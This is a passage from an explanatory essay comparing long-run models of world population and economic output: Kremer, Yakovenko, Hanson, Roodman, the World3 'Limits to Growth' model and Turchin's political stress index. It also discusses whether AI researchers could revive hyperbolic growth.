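Kremer used the isolated regions as a second test. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and the same population density, the largest region had the most inventors, so it should have advanced fastest and had the densest population by the time Columbus restored contact.

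Every region in the model starts with 0.031 people per square kilometre. Kremer chose the value of g that gives the right density for the Old World, then calculated what the model implies for the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
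| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the expected order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120.

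The densities fit less well. The model's figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one, and Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, though Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, the model needs population growth of about 3.4% a year per billion people, more than six times the slope of the line fitted to world history. Assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC would close part of this gap.

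A more basic objection is that large regions have other advantages. The Old World had most of the wild cereals and large animals that people managed to domesticate. This could have put it first even if a larger population did not increase invention, and four or five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Still, the ranking is evidence for the model that does not depend on the shape of the world population curve, and it could easily have contradicted the model.

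### Richer people had fewer children

The curve would have failed before 2026 for biological reasons alone. If population can at most double in each 25-year generation, its growth rate cannot exceed 2.8% a year. The 1960 curve passes that limit in 1991.

However, the acceleration stopped because people chose to have smaller families. Growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now about 0.8%. In 1990 the average woman had 3.3 children. The average is now 2.3, and in more than half of all countries it is below the 2.1 needed to keep population stable in the long run, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

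Kremer's full model includes the demographic transition, the change from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to the number of people the land can feed, but in the full version it adjusts gradually and its growth rate depends on income. More income means that more children survive when people are very poor, but it means fewer births when they are richer, perhaps because parents give up higher wages to raise children or spend more on educating each one.

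For most of history, technology improved so slowly that population could keep up, so income per person stayed near subsistence. Invention sped up as population grew, but the fastest rate at which people can reproduce stayed the same. If that rate is 2% a year, the line fitted to the historical data implies that population can no longer keep up above 3.8 billion people, roughly the world population of 1971. Beyond that point, income per person rises faster, and population growth slows as more people become rich enough to want small families.

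Population growth had already levelled off when Kremer published the model in 1993, so it explained the start of the slowdown only in hindsight. But he also wrote that rising incomes, not famine or environmental collapse, would bring growth down. The three decades since have been an out-of-sample test, and population growth has fallen by almost half while average incomes have risen.

No one could have predicted this from von Foerster's data. The number of children that well-off people want had hardly affected world population, because so few people had ever been well off.

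Forecasts of a population explosion may also have helped to prevent one. By the 1970s they had alarmed many governments, and India and China ran large campaigns to lower birth rates. But births also fell in countries without such campaigns, so this can be only part of the explanation.

The demographic transition broke one link in the loop. Better technology still raises output, but the extra output now makes people richer instead of more numerous.

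### One curve or several

Plotting 1/N against time is a simple way to check whether growth was ever hyperbolic. If N = C/(T − t), then 1/N = (T − t)/C, which is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Kremer's population figures give much less stable dates. A straight line through 1/N for the years 1 and 800 reaches zero around 3500, one through the years 1 and 1600 around 2325, and one through 1650 and 1800 around 2030. These hindcasts are crude because each uses only two points, but they suggest that the curve became much steeper at some time after 1600.

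Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reaches a similar conclusion from estimates for 10,000 BC to 2023. Until about 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially and took about 1,900 years to double. For growth from then until 1700, Yakovenko adds a second term to the exponential equation:

dN/dt = N/D + N²/C

While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential, with D equal to 2,800 years. The second term exceeds the first once population passes C/D, or 390 million, which happened around 1200. Even then, growth accelerated slowly. The singularity on this curve is in the year 3130, and if population had stayed on it, only about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

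Around 1700, the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled. From then until 2000, growth was close to hyperbolic, with a singularity in 2030. On this account, von Foerster and his colleagues found a real pattern but were wrong to think it covered two thousand years. A forecaster who fitted Yakovenko's equation to all the data available in 1700 would have misjudged today's population by a factor of ten.

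Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Fossil fuels can hardly explain the first century of this growth. In Kremer's figures, world population rose by 290 million between 1700 and 1800, and 170 million of that was in China, which had not industrialised.

It is also uncertain whether the change around 1700 was a real break. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full series, but found one when he ended the series in 1960. With data this rough, one equation with large random disturbances can fit about as well as two equations with smaller ones.

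Since 2000, population has fallen below the hyperbola. To describe this, Yakovenko borrows a formula that physicists use for quantities that approach zero without reaching it:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

On this curve, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The forecast already looks doubtful, because the UN projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) put the population in July 2026 at 8.30 billion and its growth at 0.83% a year, while the formula implies growth of about 0.4%. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but that does not explain a growth rate twice as high. The predicted fall after 2030 mirrors the earlier rise because the formula is symmetric, not because of anything known about births and deaths.

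*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) proposes one equation for population over the past 12,000 years, in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(KN), where N is the population. Growth accelerates to a singularity if K is positive and slows down if K is negative. The equation can describe every period because K may change between periods, including from positive to negative around 1970. But it does not predict when K will change, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. With the current K, population would reach 74 billion in 2260. If the Earth could support only 2 billion people and that limit took effect now, population would halve by 2064.

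These forecasts range from collapse to a ninefold increase, although they all come from curves that fit past population well. The UN's demographers use much more detail, including the number of people of each age and the birth rate in each country. This detail is useful for forecasting the next few decades because most people who will become parents in that time have already been born.

### Turning money into researchers

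Scott Alexander argues in the Slate Star Codex essay *1960* (2019) that AI could restore the broken link between wealth and the number of inventors. The essay is based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Alexander credits with most of the ideas. In the old loop, more wealth meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Industrial societies put their wealth into machines instead, and these replaced people in fields and factories but not in research. As Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". If AI systems can do research, even without being much more intelligent than people, a society can again turn wealth into inventors by building more of these systems.

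The argument is easy to put into an equation. Let technology A equal 1 today, and suppose that a fixed number of human researchers raises it by 2% a year. Output is proportional to A, and society spends a fixed share of it on machine researchers whose cost does not change. Machine research then also rises in proportion to A. If it equals a fraction m of human research today,

dA/dt = 0.02A(1 + mA)

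This has the same form as Yakovenko's equation for population before 1700. Without machines, m is 0 and A grows by 2% a year forever. With any m above zero, A reaches infinity in ln(1 + 1/m)/0.02 years. If machines do as much research as people today, that is 35 years. If they do 1% as much, it is 231 years, and the growth rate takes the first 196 years to rise from 2% to 4%. For most of that time, a forecaster looking only at past growth would have little reason to doubt that it was exponential.

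Machine researchers would also avoid the biological limit of the old loop. People need about 20 years to raise and educate a researcher, but a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips. Chip and electricity production would have limits too, though not necessarily the same ones. Alexander expects growth to meet some other bottleneck eventually.

The result depends heavily on machines replacing researchers instead of only helping them. In a comment below the essay, Alexander doubts that AI tools for scientists would be enough. If one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, giving that researcher a second system will not triple it. In the equation, a tool that causes a one-time doubling of everyone's productivity raises growth from 2% to 4% a year, and growth then stays at 4%. Hyperbolic growth requires that more spending always buys proportionally more research.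 The equation also assumes that new ideas do not become harder to find. If they do, growth will be slower and may have no singularity.

Even if machines fully replaced researchers, the loop could break again, much as it did when people stopped turning extra income into extra children long before they ran out of food or space. The equation assumes that society always spends the same share of output on machine research. If companies and governments instead kept that spending fixed while output rose, the number of machine researchers would stay constant and growth would be exponential.

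## Ten thousand years of economic output as one series

Since the demographic transition, population has been a poor guide to how fast society is growing. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, is a better one because it also rises when people become richer. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population grew by about a quarter.

The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher David Roodman each fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product that start in the Stone Age, using many of the same historical sources. Hanson models growth as a few long exponential periods, each far faster than the one before, while Roodman models it as a single process that speeds up as the economy gets larger, with random shocks along the way.

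### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides economic history into "growth modes", each with a fixed doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny sector that grows much faster than the economy around it. For a long time it is too small to affect total output, and then it overtakes the rest of the economy.

The simplest way to combine the modes is to add them up. Hanson preferred a formula that allows each switch to be sharp or gradual. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one,

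total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value close to zero spreads it over a longer time. The table gives the best-fitting values.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | a for the switch to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
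| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour. The switch from farming to industry has been slow, in his account, because the two helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better tools.

This three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. However, the model has eight adjustable parameters to the hyperbola's three, so it would probably fit better even if growth had accelerated smoothly.

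Hanson's formula implies that world output will double every 6.3 years by the end of the switch to industry, which is faster than it has ever doubled. The fit puts the midpoint of the switch in 2020, when growth should be midway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Hanson's numbers therefore imply that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it actually doubled. The data Hanson used also adjust modern output for improvements in goods that official statistics miss, but extending that adjustment to 2019 raises actual growth only to 2.3-fold.

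### Dating the next mode

Hanson forecast a fourth mode by assuming that the next switch would resemble earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hanson got a third ratio, also about 150, by comparing hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

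The date of the next growth mode depends on how long industry lasts. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1996, or in 1976 if it had lasted for as many as farming. Brain size doubled about 16 times, and the same number of doublings under industry would put the next mode in 2072. Counting only the growth of each mode's own part of the economy while that part was the largest gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

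These forecasts are fragile because they rely on so few transitions. A sum of four exponentials fits history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but it gives a next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years and dates for the next transition from 1963 to 2162. The predicted speed also depends on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which no one has observed. If the real figure is 19 years, as it was for output after 2000, industry grew only 48 times as fast as farming. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of five months rather than two weeks.

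Hanson also ran a hindcast with data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in Hanson's data. The version Hanson preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry in 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, so Hanson considers growth rates easier to estimate than transition dates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the hindcast did not test whether the method can predict a growth mode that has hardly begun, as forecasting the next one requires.

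Hanson's account suggests that a sector growing much faster than the economy may be an early sign of a new growth mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone in 1750 might have used the growth of science to estimate how fast the industrial economy would grow. Computer hardware, which for decades doubled in performance every year or two, could be a similar sign today. But Hanson cautions that such sectors almost always slow down as the size of the economy limits them.

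### One process with random shocks

Roodman's equation needs no separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted it to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019. The paper dates from June 2020, although Roodman posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so its forecasts take no account of anything since 2019. The equation is

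dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term sY^(1+B) is the growth that comes from reinvesting output in people, machines and ideas. B is the scale effect, which determines how much faster a larger economy grows. Since 1 + B takes the place of r in the basic growth equation, any B above zero makes this term hyperbolic. δY is a steady percentage loss as machines wear out and people forget skills. The last term adds the shocks, where dW is a random step up or down and σ sets how large the steps are.

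Shocks have lasting effects in Roodman's equation. A plague makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly. By contrast, curve fitting usually treats each departure from a smooth line as an isolated error, so a plague in one century leaves the next century's growth unchanged. With B at 0.55, halving output multiplies the time left until the singularity by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. That would delay a singularity 5,000 years away by 2,300 years, and one 100 years away by 46 years.

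Early luck therefore has a large effect on when growth takes off. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, Roodman shows 20 simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BC. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them, and in some it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the percentage growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and the chance that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

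Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BC onward, and most of the real figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. Staying near the middle is not a demanding test, because the simulated histories differ so much.

A stricter test is to fit the equation only to the data before each date and then predict the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. If the equation were right, any given three consecutive figures would all be that high only about one time in a thousand. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that the model leaves out a lot.

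### What a chance of 10⁻⁶⁹ means

The figure of 10⁻⁶⁹ is the probability that the simulated economy would escape the singularity if Roodman's equation held forever. The real economy is certain to escape it, because real output cannot become infinite. The simulated probability is tiny because reinvestment in 2019 outweighed losses so heavily that only an extraordinary run of bad shocks could push the simulated economy into permanent decline.

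The calculation assumes that the equation is right. A forecaster who sees a 1% chance that the equation will stop holding before the explosion must put the chance of no explosion at about 1%, which is 10⁶⁷ times Roodman's estimate. His estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data. When he started the series a million years ago and used annual data after 1950, the probability of no explosion fell to 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹, while the median date moved by only 13 years, to 2060.

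Roodman does not expect output to become infinite either, and takes the result as a sign that "the human project is intrinsically unstable". The argument for instability comes from economics as well as from the data. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology that produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. This multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because technology improves along with the other inputs.

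Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman therefore considers their steady growth an assumption rather than a finding.

Instability can also lead to collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy started to explode and then collapsed. Roodman thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth, but he also counts an AI disaster among the ways growth could end in collapse.

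### An earlier date from share prices

Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) seems to support the date of 2047. They fitted curves to world population, world output and several stock-market indices, and concluded that all pointed to a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds. For world output, Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating one, and the curve fitted acceptably with each. For population, a plain hyperbolic curve gave 2078. Adding waves that speed up as the singularity approaches gave 2056 for the best fit and 2079 for the next best. The ten-year margin comes from refitting the curve with waves to overlapping versions of the same population data, excluding the version that ended in 1970, which gave noticeably different results.

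The best fit to the Dow Jones index since 1790 put the singularity in 2053, but Johansen and Sornette had discarded most of the fits because their parameters fell outside a range based on earlier work on stock-market crashes. The best fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They took this as a sign that the change of regime had begun, reasoning that growth in real systems slows before it reaches a singularity. They may be right, but this interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth would count in its favour.

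### Output figures built from theory

Nobody measured output in ancient times, so researchers calculate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied four million people by $400 a year, which the economist Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. Between the few early dates for which Maddison estimated income per person, Roodman assumed that it rose and fell with population. This assumption gives the wrong result for the Black Death. Historians think European incomes rose after it because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

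Hanson's figures come from the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes from the speed of population growth, using a relationship between the two observed from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. Early output figures therefore add little information to the population estimates, and some of what they add comes from theory.

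The population estimates are also weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found little evidence that growth was accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. In the population data up to 1700, the estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

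The early acceleration is uncertain because it depends on rough population estimates. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061% a year from then to 1500. If the population in the year 1 was actually 50% larger, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since one widely used database gives a margin of 75% either way for that date.

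Yakovenko reached the opposite conclusion from similar data, finding that population rose faster than exponentially between 3000 BC and 1700. But by about 1200, after more than four thousand years, Yakovenko's accelerating curve is only twice as high as an exponential curve that matches its early years. The case for acceleration over that period therefore depends on a twofold difference, and the population figures could be wrong by nearly that much.

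Such errors affect Roodman's date less than they affect the claim about ancient growth. In one test, Roodman divided the oldest output figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less. In another, he multiplied the original figures by the same amounts. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Because each test moved all the figures in the same direction, neither covers errors that differ from one century to the next. The results still suggest that the date depends mostly on modern data, which raise the more serious doubt about it.

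### Slower than the curve since 1960

Since 1960, each new figure for world output has fallen at a lower percentile of the range that Roodman's equation predicted than the one before. The equation bases expected growth on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth rate. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55, the annual growth rate is 1/(0.55 × T), where T is the number of years until output becomes infinite. A curve that becomes infinite in 2047 should therefore have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7%. Starting the curve from that lower rate moves the singularity to around 2070.

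The forecast date has also been getting later. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the median to 2047. With De Long's output figures up to 2000, the median date was 2022.

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson writes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1900, and asks whether growth could rise to 30%. In the full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he writes that income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years. He explains both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration by the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to a larger population.

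If so, 2047 is a poor forecast of when AI will transform the economy. Roodman's equation has no separate term for population, so it projects the old feedback loop forward as if it had never broken. If AI restored the loop, output might grow roughly as the equation implies, but a curve fitted to the past cannot show when AI will restore it.

Roodman replies that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth in the leading economies has been so steady. Some attribute it to steady growth in population, and hence in the number of people who can look for new ideas. Yet in the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising by about 1.7% a year. The steady growth might therefore be a pause of a century or two. This is a good reason not to assume growth will stay at 3%, but it doesn't make 2047 any more likely.

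### Can the data separate the two readings?

Roodman formally tested accelerating growth against a constant growth rate, and rejected the constant rate. Garfinkel points out that this doesn't rule out growth that was slow for thousands of years and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. The high figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fit such a jump better than they fit Roodman's equation.

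Garfinkel also finds it hard to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain if a large population was the main cause. China was about as advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, but most of the key inventions came from Britain. Many economic historians instead describe a change in how growth worked. Robert Allen, for example, argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines in Britain and almost nowhere else.

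In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defends the view that growth accelerated continuously. He argues that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argues that if historians' guesses about ancient population are too unreliable to use, then the impression that growth came in distinct revolutions is too unreliable as well. Christiano adds that growth sped up continuously after 1500, the only period with fairly good data. Garfinkel replies that a single transition spread over several centuries would look much the same, and that some of the population growth in this period came from the introduction of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which had little to do with the size of the economy.

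The existing data probably cannot settle whether growth followed an accelerating pattern. *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends that pattern, describes the data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Better estimates for the period before 1500 would help most, but they would require new archaeological evidence.

The choice of model matters less than it seems for predicting whether growth will speed up again. Garfinkel accepts that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump could be above 50%. Roodman notes that Hanson's reasoning, carried further, also leads to a singularity. If a growth mode with a doubling time of two weeks arrived and lasted for about as many doublings as earlier modes, the next mode would follow within months.

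The two readings differ more about how much warning people would get. On Roodman's curve, a growth rate of 3.7% a year would take about 25 years to double. Hanson describes a new mode that becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. The year before, the effect is less than a fifteenth as large. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A gradual rise in world growth over the next two decades would favour Roodman's reading, but steady growth would fit both Hanson's and the ordinary expectation that no new mode is coming.

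## Larger models of resources, collapse and political unrest

A curve for population or output has no term for raw materials, pollution or politics. Two research groups have included such factors in their models and made forecasts that can now be compared with events. In 1972, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a computer model called World3 to argue that economic growth would probably end in collapse within a hundred years. In 2010, Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to studying history, forecast political unrest in the United States around 2020.

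### Five linked sectors

The MIT team built World3 for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials, and presented it in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which has sold about ten million copies. The model runs from 1900 to 2100 and has five sectors: population, industry, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each sector contains stocks, such as the number of people or the area of farmland, and every stock changes by the same rule:

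new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time step

The flows in each sector depend on stocks in the others. Factories make fertiliser for farms, use up ores and fuels, and release pollution. Food, health services, pollution and crowding determine life expectancy and therefore the number of deaths.

The science writer Brian Hayes rebuilt the program for his 2012 American Scientist article, *Computation and the Human Predicament*, and counted about 150 equations. Only 33 describe stocks and flows. The rest pass information between sectors, and the model needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

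Some of these numbers were guesses. The MIT team assumed that pollution at ten times the 1970 level would have almost no effect on life expectancy, and that a hundred times that level would have a large one. They tried several curves and kept this one because the choice hardly changed the overall pattern. In their view, the feedback loops determine whether a society grows steadily or collapses, and the exact numbers mainly affect the timing.

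### How delays produce overshoot

Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output to invest in further factories. Shortages and pollution eventually slow this growth, but only after long delays. A newborn cannot have children for about 15 years, some carcinogens take up to 20 years to cause symptoms, and a population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after families shrink to replacement size.

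A delay in responding does more harm when the system is growing faster. Suppose pollution rises by 3% a year and nobody reacts until 20 years after it passes a safe level. By then it is 81% above that level. If it had risen by 0.5% a year, it would be 10% above. A decline follows when the overshoot also damages resources that society depends on, for example by eroding farmland.

In the "standard run", the MIT team assumed no major change in how society works. The simulated world enters the 1970s having used only about 5% of its original resources, with enough left for 250 years at the rate of use at that time. Industry keeps growing and the best ores run out, so mining takes more and more capital. Eventually investment no longer replaces equipment as fast as it wears out. Industry then shrinks, and the farms and hospitals that depend on it decline too. Population rises for a while before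 hunger and poor health care bring it down.

A supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts only 60 if use grows by 4% a year, and a supply twice as large lasts 76. When the MIT team doubled the resources in World3, growth continued a little longer, until pollution stopped it. They then cut both resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, and food ran short instead. To avoid a collapse, they had to assume that people also deliberately limited births and industrial output.

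The team left the vertical scales off its graphs and warned that the exact timing of events had no meaning. But it also wrote that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Critics have reasonably treated that statement as a forecast.

### Technical progress and prices

The economist William Nordhaus attacked the MIT approach in 1973 and again after the team updated World3 in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reproduced the decline with a very small model. Its main equation is

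Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

where Y is output, H the level of technology, L labour, R the resources used each year, T land and K capital. Land is fixed, and capital stays in proportion to output. If population grows at rate n, resource use shrinks at rate d and technology improves at rate h, then

growth of income per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1d)/0.8

Nordhaus set population growth (n) at 1% a year and the decline in resources (d) at 0.5%. With these values, whether people end up destitute or rich depends on the rate of technical progress. Without any, income per person falls by about 0.3% a year, because more people share the same land and fewer resources. Income per person rises if technology improves by more than 0.25% a year. Nordhaus put the historical rate in rich countries at 1% to 2%, and a rate of 1% makes income per person grow by 0.9% a year.

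World3 has no single technology parameter like Nordhaus's h. The MIT team thought birth control pills and oil rigs affected society too differently to share one variable, so they added each technology separately, usually as a one-time improvement. A one-time improvement only delays the point at which exponential growth reaches a limit, whereas h keeps raising output every year.

Nordhaus's equation has its own optimistic assumption, that labour and capital can make up for almost any shortage of resources. This follows from setting the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 1. If the elasticity is below 1, each unit of output needs some minimum of resources, and only technical progress that keeps lowering this minimum can prevent a decline. Nordhaus acknowledged that theory alone could not settle which assumption was right.

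A group at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique in 1973. Two of its members, Sam Cole and Robert Curnow, wrote that without firm evidence "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary" (quoted in MacNeil 2025, *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*). The group found that steady technical progress in every sector postponed the collapse indefinitely. The MIT team answered that exponential growth will naturally continue in a model with "exponential technologies". This is a fair reply, but the same objection applies to a model that collapses because its technology does not keep improving.

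Economists also criticised World3 for leaving out prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers switch to aluminium, scrap dealers recycle more and mining companies start mining poorer deposits. In the model, scarcity makes resources costlier to extract but does not lead anyone to find a substitute.

The Sussex critics' most damaging test was to start the world model in 1850 instead of 1900, which made it collapse by 1970, according to eoinaldo in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. If the model's constants were wrong for the 50 years before 1900, the MIT team needed some reason to think they would hold for the 200 years after it, even if they were never meant for the nineteenth century.

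### Fifty years of comparisons

The 1992 update included dates that critics could check. Nordhaus reports that in its baseline run, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization instead show that the world's food supply per person has risen by about a tenth since 1994. The MIT team never claimed that its dates were exact, but an error of more than 30 years is large in a model that covers 200 years.

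Others have compared World3 with broader sets of data and found it accurate. Graham Turner did this in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time the standard run fitted better than two more hopeful scenarios from the 1972 book. Herrington (2021), *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with a newer version of the model. The article is based on a thesis the same researcher wrote under another surname, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, which covers ten variables and four scenarios. All four scenarios fitted closely, and the two best were one with doubled resources, which ends in a sharp decline, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a moderate decline.

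Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's parameters to fit eight series of data, most of them covering 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18% but worsened the fit for food, resources and human welfare. In the new version, industrial output peaks around the present day and a collapse begins between 2024 and 2030. By December 2026, neither world population nor world output had started to fall.

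With so many adjustable numbers, a model can fit the data for the wrong reasons. When a computer fitted World3 to historical data, it raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to an impossible 102%. The best values also depended on where the search started, so quite different versions of the model can match the same history about equally well.

Nebel and colleagues point to a fall in the UN's Human Development Index after 2019 and a rise in the world death rate in 2020 as signs of the turning point. Both changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the index has since risen above its 2019 level.

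These comparisons can't show whether a collapse is coming, because the scenarios hardly differ before a collapse begins. Branderhorst found that several variables diverge significantly only after 2020, so earlier data on those variables can fit a scenario with a collapse about as well as one without. This is probably why Turner, Herrington, and Nebel and colleagues disagreed about which scenario fits best.

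World3's equations make the problem worse. In the version the MIT team published in 1974, obtaining resources takes 5% of industrial capital as long as at least 60% of the original stock remains. The share rises to 10% when half the stock remains, 20% when 40% remains and 50% when 30% remains. This steep rise causes the collapse in the standard run, but data from the decades when the share stays at 5% contain no information about it. The remaining stock is also among the hardest quantities to measure. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in, and they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable.

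They add that the relationships in World3 hold only while growth continues, because people would reorganise society during a collapse. The model's curves after their peak are therefore of little use as a forecast, even to researchers who expect the decline to begin soon.

### Wages, elites and state debt

Turchin's forecast for the United States came from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed to explain revolutions in early modern states. As Roman describes it, the theory extends Malthus's account of population and food by adding elites and the state.

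The process starts when the supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them. Wages fall behind output per person, and employers keep the difference. More people then become rich or train for elite careers, but the number of powerful positions, such as the 100 seats in the US Senate, barely changes. Some disappointed candidates turn against the established elite and find supporters among workers whose living standards have stagnated. A government with heavy debts and little public trust struggles to buy off its opponents or suppress them.

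Turchin combined these pressures in a political stress index:

stress = mass discontent × elite competition × state weakness

Mass discontent rises as wages fall relative to output per person, and as the urban share of the population and the share in their twenties grow. Elite competition rises with the number of elite members per government position and falls as elites' relative incomes rise. State weakness is public debt as a share of output, multiplied by a measure of distrust in government.

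Multiplying the three terms makes the index very sensitive to increases in all of them at once. If relative wages fall by 20%, which raises discontent by 25%, while elite competition rises by 50% and state weakness by 60%, the index triples. If Turchin had averaged the terms instead, it would have risen by only 45%. Multiplication reflects the idea that angry workers achieve little without leaders and that a strong state can survive both. But American history contains too few outbreaks of unrest to show whether the terms should be multiplied, averaged or combined in some other way.

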